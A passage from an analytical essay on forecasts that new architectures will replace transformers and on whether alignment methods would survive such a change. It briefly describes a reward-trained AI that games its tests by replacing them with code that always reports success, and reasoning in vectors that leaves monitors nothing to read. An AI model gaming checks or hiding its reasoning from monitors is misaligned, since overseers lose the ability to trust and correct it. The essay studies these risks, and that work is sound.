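Other markets distinguish transformers from new architectures differently. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing of information between tokens. Nemotron-H would probably fail that test, because only four of its 28 mixing layers use attention. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* counts a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a new architecture, as long as the model is also much better than earlier ones. A successful hybrid could therefore count as a transformer in one market and as a new architecture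 in another.

### Gao's market

Gao set clearer rules for the Manifold question *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art). The answer would be "yes" if the best language model was still recognisable as a modified transformer, and "no" only if its architecture differed from the transformer at least as much as the transformer differs from recurrent networks. Gao would settle any case that was too close to call as "yes".

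By those rules, the answer at the start of January 2026 was "yes", since no other architecture had clearly overtaken the transformer. Two related markets have now settled with results that support the same answer. One of them, Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark*, records that the leading system on that hard mathematics test before 2026 was based on a transformer.

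A year earlier, the Manifold market *Will a new deep learning paradigm replace the transformer* had resolved "no" for the end of 2024. To count, a new method had to do without attention layers and appear in several leading models. The market's creator thought a better method would spread much faster than the transformer had, because AI now attracted so much interest. One trader suggested Mamba. Its layers did spread, but mostly in models that also used attention layers, which wouldn't have met the market's conditions.

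A trader in Gao's market bet on "yes" because companies would be unlikely to risk a huge training run on an unfamiliar design. This argument is strongest over short periods. A design that hasn't had a large training run by December is very unlikely to lead the field in January, so traders needed little skill to reach 97% in Gao's market two weeks before the deadline. The earlier forecasts are more informative. About a year before their deadlines, Manifold traders gave transformers a 68% chance and Metaculus forecasters gave them 87%. The Metaculus forecasters were closer to the truth, though the two questions weren't identical.

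### Scoring the HRM forecast

The Brier score measures how far a stated probability was from the outcome. If p is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The 2025 forecast that a small HRM-inspired model would be as good as GPT-4 had a probability of about 75%, and a commenter gave it 10%. No model met the conditions in time, so the outcome counts as 0. The squared error is 0.75², or 0.5625, for the 75% forecast and 0.10², or 0.01, for the 10% forecast.

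Squaring the difference penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance, saying 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Saying 0% raises it to 0.10, and saying 30% raises it to 0.13.

The commenter clearly did better on this question, but one question is little evidence about either person's judgement. A perfectly calibrated person who says 75% will be wrong a quarter of the time and will score 0.5625 each time they are wrong. The forecaster gave the prediction a 25% chance of failing and the commenter gave it a 90% chance, so the failure was 3.6 times as probable on the commenter's view. Someone who had thought both views equally likely to be right should now give the commenter's view a probability of about 78%. The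 commenter had also described their 10% estimate as "off the top of my head".

Published forecasts aren't a fair sample either. *2025 in AI predictions* found that the forecasts it checked had mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive short-term progress.

The simple Brier score also requires a clear yes-or-no outcome. The same review covered a 2024 prediction that within a year researchers would mostly stop using Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. A rival method called Muon had become popular, so the reviewer marked the prediction "partially correct", which can't be scored as 0 or 1. Forecasts about architectures often have this problem because developers can adopt part of a design.

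### How much should one result change a forecast?

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Multiplying the starting odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The following figures are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose that 2% of new architectures eventually succeed, whatever definition of success the forecaster has chosen.

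1. Out of 1,000 new designs, 20 will succeed and 980 will fail.
2. Suppose 60% of the successes and 20% of the failures produce a striking result in a small experiment. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. This leaves 12 successes and 196 failures, so a design with such a result has a 12 in 208 chance of success, or about 6%.
3. An independent team then tests these designs at large scale. Suppose the result holds up for half of the remaining successes and one in twenty of the remaining failures. The likelihood ratio is 10. This leaves six successes and about ten failures, so the chance of success is about 38%.

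The calculation in odds is 0.0204 × 3 × 10 = 0.61, which gives a probability of 0.61/1.61, or about 38%. The striking result alone roughly triples the probability of success, but the design is still very likely to fail because failures are so much more common to begin with.

The next table varies the assumptions. In the last row, the large-scale test goes badly, so its ratio is below one.

| Starting probability | Ratio for small result | Probability after it | Ratio for large-scale test | Probability after both |
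|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 10 | 38% |
| 0.5% | 3 | 1.5% | 10 | 13% |
| 10% | 3 | 25% | 10 | 77% |
| 2% | 1.5 | 3% | 10 | 23% |
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 3 | 16% |
| 2% | 3 | 6% | 0.2 | 1.2% |

The same two results would move a forecaster who started at 0.5% to 13% and one who started at 10% to 77%, so people can disagree strongly about a new design while agreeing about the evidence. The 0.5% row is close to the rough estimate of any one candidate's chance of replacing the transformer. The 10% row is more suitable if partial use counts as success.

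The rule also shows how strong the evidence must be to justify a forecast. Moving from 2% to 75% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 147, and moving from 10% to 75% takes a ratio of 27. The loose terms of the HRM forecast might justify starting higher than 2%, but a design that will succeed at language is nowhere near 27 times as likely to score well on a few kinds of puzzle as one that won't.

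Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if each result adds new information. HRM did well on Sudoku, mazes and ARC puzzles, but one team ran all three tests with the same model and similar training methods, so whatever helped it on one probably helped it on the others. Counting a ratio of 3 for each result would raise a probability of 2% to 36%, but the three together might justify a ratio of only 4 or 5.

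It's also easy to count a striking result twice. All seven designs in this history attracted attention with striking results, so the 14% rate of partial use already reflects such results. A forecaster who starts from 14% shouldn't multiply the odds by 3 again for the announcement. A large-scale replication with a likelihood ratio of 10 would still be new evidence, and would raise 14% to about 62%.

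NVIDIA's large test of state-space models came closest to such a replication, although Mamba's inventors took part. It gave much stronger evidence for hybrids than for pure state-space models, and hybrids were also adopted more widely.

### The seven episodes compared

The table lists one important safety claim for each design, who made it and which test did most to settle it. The delay is the time from the claim to the test, unless stated otherwise.

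| Design | Claim | Who made it | Most decisive test | Delay | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule networks | Harder to fool with adversarial examples | Hinton, Sabour and Frosst, the designers | Gu, Wu and Tresp's vote attack | About 3 years | None in leading models |
| Neural ODEs | Continuity makes them robust | Yan and colleagues, who studied the design | Huang and colleagues' attacks that didn't rely on the usual gradient | About 1 year | Scientific modelling; the mathematics of image generators |
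| Liquid networks | Readable and reliable control with very few neurons | Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, the designers | Farsang and colleagues' driving comparison at equal size | About 4 years | Mainly research |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | More accurate and easier to interpret than multilayer perceptrons | Liu and colleagues, the designers | Yu, Yu and Wang's comparison at equal size and computation | About 3 months | Fitting scientific data |
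| State-space models | Interpretability tools might not work on them | A LessWrong user | Paulo, Marshall and Belrose's tests of existing tools | Less than a year after Mamba appeared | Hybrid language models |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | So efficient that it could soon lead to a small model as good as GPT-4 | A LessWrong user | ARC Prize's replacement of its modules with an ordinary transformer | About 2 weeks | Mainly research |
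| Latent reasoning | Leading models will stop reasoning in readable text | Kokotajlo and colleagues, in *AI 2027* | None yet; the scenario's date is March 2027 | Still open | Looped layers reported in one leading model |

Some of these tests were less conclusive than others. Huang and colleagues, for example, didn't test the networks that Yan and colleagues had built, and the Kolmogorov–Arnold comparison covered accuracy but not interpretability. ARC Prize's test undermined the argument for the HRM forecast, but the forecast wasn't settled until its deadline passed.

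The table can't show whether anyone is well calibrated, because only the HRM forecast came with a probability. The other claims are statements that something is true or might happen.

Even with a forecast probability for each of seven designs, we could learn little about how accurate the forecasts were. If each design independently had a 2% chance of replacing the transformer, all seven would fail 87% of the time, and at 10% each they would still all fail 48% of the time. With 100 independent designs, we would expect about two successes at 2% and about ten at 10%, a difference large enough to detect.

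The forecasting sites have the same problem. A single outcome on 1 January 2027 will settle the 72%, 90% and 98% forecasts on Metaculus, so together they provide only one test. Even events with a 98% chance should fail to happen about one time in fifty, so a "yes" would be little evidence that the forecasters were right to be that confident.

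## Would today's alignment research survive a change of architecture?

Most existing safety work would probably remain useful if developers replaced the transformer but still trained models on human text, though researchers would have to adapt some methods. Far less would remain useful if AI systems learned mainly from rewards and kept learning after release. Researchers disagree about whether such systems are coming, and therefore about how much effort to spend on designs unlike today's language models. A design with a 1% chance of replacing the transformer might still deserve attention if it would make most existing safety work useless.

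### Betting on known methods

Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, argued in 2016 that alignment researchers should concentrate on "prosaic" AI. This means AI that can do what people do, but that developers build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. The case has four premises:

- There was a reasonable chance, above 10%, that developers would build such AI.
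- Researchers could start at once, because most ideas for aligning it depended only weakly on details such as the architecture.
- Even if powerful AI turned out to need a new idea, it would probably reuse many known techniques and share their problems.
- Alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, and AI that arrives soon is more likely to be prosaic.

Christiano also put a limit on how much researchers lose by not knowing which architecture will be used. Suppose each possible architecture needed completely different alignment work, and the most likely one had a 25% chance. Researchers who worked on that one would have a 75% chance of wasting their effort, so knowing the right architecture in advance would make them at most four times as productive. More generally, if the most likely architecture has probability p, the factor is at most 1/p.

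The history of training from human judgements supports Christiano's view, since the method is older than the first GPT model yet later worked well on transformers.

However, the 1/p limit is about average productivity, so it doesn't much help researchers who turn out to have chosen the wrong design and have no time to start again. The LessWrong post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* raises a different objection. It agrees with optimists that language models contain no hidden planner scheming for power, but takes this as a sign that they lack something general intelligence needs. If so, their good behaviour is little evidence about systems that have it. This objection is weaker now that researchers can study some worrying behaviour in existing systems, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

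Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly assumes that leading AI will continue to come from the current paradigm, and it concedes that many of its proposals would "no longer be appropriate" after a change. But it defines the paradigm very broadly, as more computing power and data, learning and search, and more efficient algorithms. State-space models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and latent reasoning all fit this definition. The paper's examples of a departure from the paradigm are systems that barely learn and computer emulations of human brains.

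Even so, one gap in the plan depends on architecture. The plan doesn't directly address goal drift, in which a system's goals change through what it learns while running. The stated reason is that the powerful reasoning such drift requires may not arise "without significant architectural innovation". Reasoning at length in vectors might be such an innovation.

### A brain-like successor

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, expects a much bigger change than the one from recurrent networks to transformers. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues as follows:

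1. People can found companies and invent technologies without outside help, and language models will never be able to. Some algorithm for this must exist, because the brain runs one, and it must be fairly simple, because the genome that encodes it is small.
2. Someone will find the algorithm, probably within 5 to 25 years. A single gaming graphics card could then train a human-level system.
3. The design will look irrelevant until shortly before it is dangerous. Getting from there to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two years.

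In the sequel, *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that such a system would be hard to align. Language models learn by imitating human text, and people who write kindly usually mean it. A brain-like system would learn from rewards instead. It would observe people's kindness but have no more reason to copy it than to copy water going over a cliff.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that feedback training, interpretability and control (ways to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted) should all transfer. Greenblatt also expected developers to build language models into any reward-based system.

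A commenter on the first post disputed the speed, arguing that early versions would be much less efficient than the brain, so someone would build a powerful one in a large data centre more than a year before a gaming card was enough. The commenter also expected developers to add imitation to get useful results sooner, and noted that Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human skill. Even for AlphaZero, going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play probably took 30 to 300 times as much computation.

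These replies make a sudden arrival less likely, but they don't show that a reward-trained system would be kind. The first premise is also weaker now. Byrnes thought language models were naturally limited to existing human knowledge. He used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found, and an AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026.

Byrnes's concern about rewards doesn't depend on a new architecture, though. Byrnes expects language models to become more deceptive if rewards shape more of their behaviour and human text shapes less of it. Research on designing better rewards, which is Byrnes's own field, could therefore be useful even if transformers aren't replaced.

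Byrnes also complains that people trying to replace language models advertise their work as controllable, robust or interpretable. The researchers who designed capsule networks, liquid networks and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks all made such claims. None of those designs turned out to be dangerous, but if Byrnes is right, developers could advertise a more capable design the same way.

### Many components instead of one

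Roman Leventov expected a less drastic change. In December 2023, soon after Mamba appeared, Leventov argued on LessWrong that powerful AI would combine about five kinds of neural network component with a few dozen conventional algorithms and a dozen or so tools, such as theorem provers. No single component is best at everything. For example, attention handles the details of the current task well, and state-space layers suit long-term memory. Leventov guessed that such a combination would come within a factor of ten of the best possible efficiency. In Leventov's view, developers would then keep it, including the transformer, because they had already invested so much in the parts.

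On this view, interpretability research on transformers is still useful but isn't enough, because a system of safe components can still be unsafe. Leventov wanted more research on steering and monitoring whole systems.

Hybrid models and language models that use tools both fit the forecast well. There is less sign of another component Leventov expected, a graph network that might have "liquid" connections. The weakest premise is the factor of ten. If another design had as large a lead over the transformer as the transformer had over the LSTM, developers would probably switch despite their investment.

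### Is safety research too focused on language models?

The LessWrong user who made the failed HRM forecast also claimed that safety researchers focus too much on language models. Developers train these models on shuffled data and then mostly stop training them, whereas people keep learning from experiences in the order they happen. The forecaster thought systems that learned like people could reach human-level intelligence much sooner, so it was a mistake to ignore them.

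Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. Byrnes also opened the Alignment Forum at random and scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that neither relied on that expectation nor concerned today's language models. This was one person's quick check, but it suggests that the field focused heavily on language models in 2025.

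The best reply is that researchers can't do much safety work on a system that can do very little. HRM solved puzzles, so it had no plans to monitor and no conversations to test. Google DeepMind argues more generally in its plan that nobody can design effective safeguards without a basic idea of how developers will build AI. This is a good reason not to move many researchers to HRM, but a weaker reason not to study how to supervise a system that changes after its tests, since researchers can already study this with language models.

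### What each method depends on

The table sorts five approaches to safety by what a new design would have to change to break them.

| Method | What it relies on | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis of attention | Attention heads | Layers that move information in other ways |
| Reading written reasoning | Long reasoning has to pass through text | Reasoning in vectors |
| Training from feedback | A model that already behaves somewhat like a person | Learning almost everything from rewards |
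| Behavioural testing | A model that stays much the same after the test | Learning after release |
| Rules on computing power | Powerful AI needs large data centres | A far more efficient design |

Only the first two depend directly on how a network's parts connect. Mamba has no attention heads, for example, so researchers had to adapt their circuit techniques to it, though some other interpretability tools needed much less change. Coconut is the clearest example of a change that affects written reasoning, because it reasons in vectors, which can leave a monitor with no text to read.

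**Training from feedback** should work on any architecture that has first learned from human text, because feedback then only has to favour some existing habits over others. Byrnes illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will write a correct version of a difficult mathematical proof. The probability is 10⁻⁵⁰ for an untrained model, 0.1% after it learns to predict text, 1% after human or AI feedback, and 30% after rewards for correct answers. Text prediction doubles the probability about 156 times, and the other two stages together double it about 8 more times.

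A system that learned from rewards alone would have no such habits. If it earned points when its code passed a set of tests, it might replace the tests with a line of code that always reports success. People could use other AI systems to help catch this, as Google DeepMind's plan proposes, but Byrnes doubts that would work on a system that keeps learning. If the system had spent six months building a company, a supervisor without that experience would have to redo most of the project to judge one decision in a thousand.

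**Behavioural tests** work on any model that people can run, whatever its architecture. But if a model keeps learning, its test results may go out of date. It might fail a test on cryptocurrency because it had no information on the subject, then become an expert after a day of reading. Testers would have to measure how fast it learns and repeat the tests after release.

**Rules on computing power** don't require looking inside the model either, but any large gain in efficiency could undermine them. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, subject to independent audits, and then move much of it away from making AI more capable. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about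 a year. If Byrnes is right about the gaming card, 15% of a large company's computing power would be far more than a dangerous project needs, and tens of thousands of groups outside the agreement could run such a project.

Efficient training is already a problem for such rules, even without a brain-like design. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the strongest may have used more. Byrnes's design would need about 2 × 10²² operations, 5,000 times fewer than 10²⁶.

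Kaplan discusses a different kind of limit, proposed by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Companies would agree on levels of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and would not pass each level until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A more efficient language model would reach the same limit with less computation, so this rule suits a new architecture better than a cap on computing power does. But pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and the rule wouldn't apply to a system that never learned to predict text.

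### Five responses to an announcement

A researcher who hears about a striking new design can ignore it, wait for a large independent test, reproduce it at small scale, adapt safety tools to it, or change their research agenda. The best choice depends on how likely the design is to succeed and how bad it would be to be unprepared if it does.

The earlier illustration of Bayes' rule started with 1,000 designs, of which 208 had striking small-scale results and 12 of those eventually succeeded. The following assumptions are also invented:

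- Following a design's progress takes one working day, reproducing it takes two weeks, adapting tools takes eight, and changing agenda takes fifty.
- Six of the 12 successes and ten of the 196 failures pass a large independent test. Nine of the successes and 49 of the failures pass a small reproduction. Researchers who wait or reproduce adapt their tools only to designs that pass.
- If a design succeeds, having tools ready saves a certain number of weeks of later work. Waiting for the large test reduces this saving by a fifth, and changing agenda at once doubles it.

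Waiting, for example, takes about 42 weeks of reading and 128 weeks of adapting tools to 16 designs. If ready tools save 100 weeks per success, the six successes save 6 × 80 = 480 weeks, for a net gain of 310 weeks. The table gives the net gain in weeks over all 208 designs.

| Response | Tools save 100 weeks | 200 weeks | 500 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a large test | 310 | 790 | 2,230 |
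| Reproduce at small scale | 20 | 920 | 3,620 |
| Adapt tools at once | −464 | 736 | 4,336 |
| Change agenda at once | −8,000 | −5,600 | 1,600 |

The chance of success is about 6% in every column, but as the stakes rise, the best response changes from waiting, to reproducing, and then to adapting tools. Changing agenda is best only when ready tools would save more than about 730 weeks.

Responses that take less work have sometimes been quick, such as ARC Prize's test of HRM and the hobbyist project on Mamba. One team can also adapt tools for everyone, so most researchers can wait as long as someone does that work. But publishing a reproduction draws attention to the design, which some researchers would see as a drawback.

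The calculation assumes that an announcement leaves time to respond. If a design could go from obscurity to superintelligence within months, tools that arrived after a large test might save nothing, and waiting would lose 170 weeks in every column. This is why Byrnes wants researchers to work on alignment and testing methods before a brain-like design looks relevant. He thinks no announcement would give enough warning, so the decision to start early has to rest on the argument about brains and rewards.
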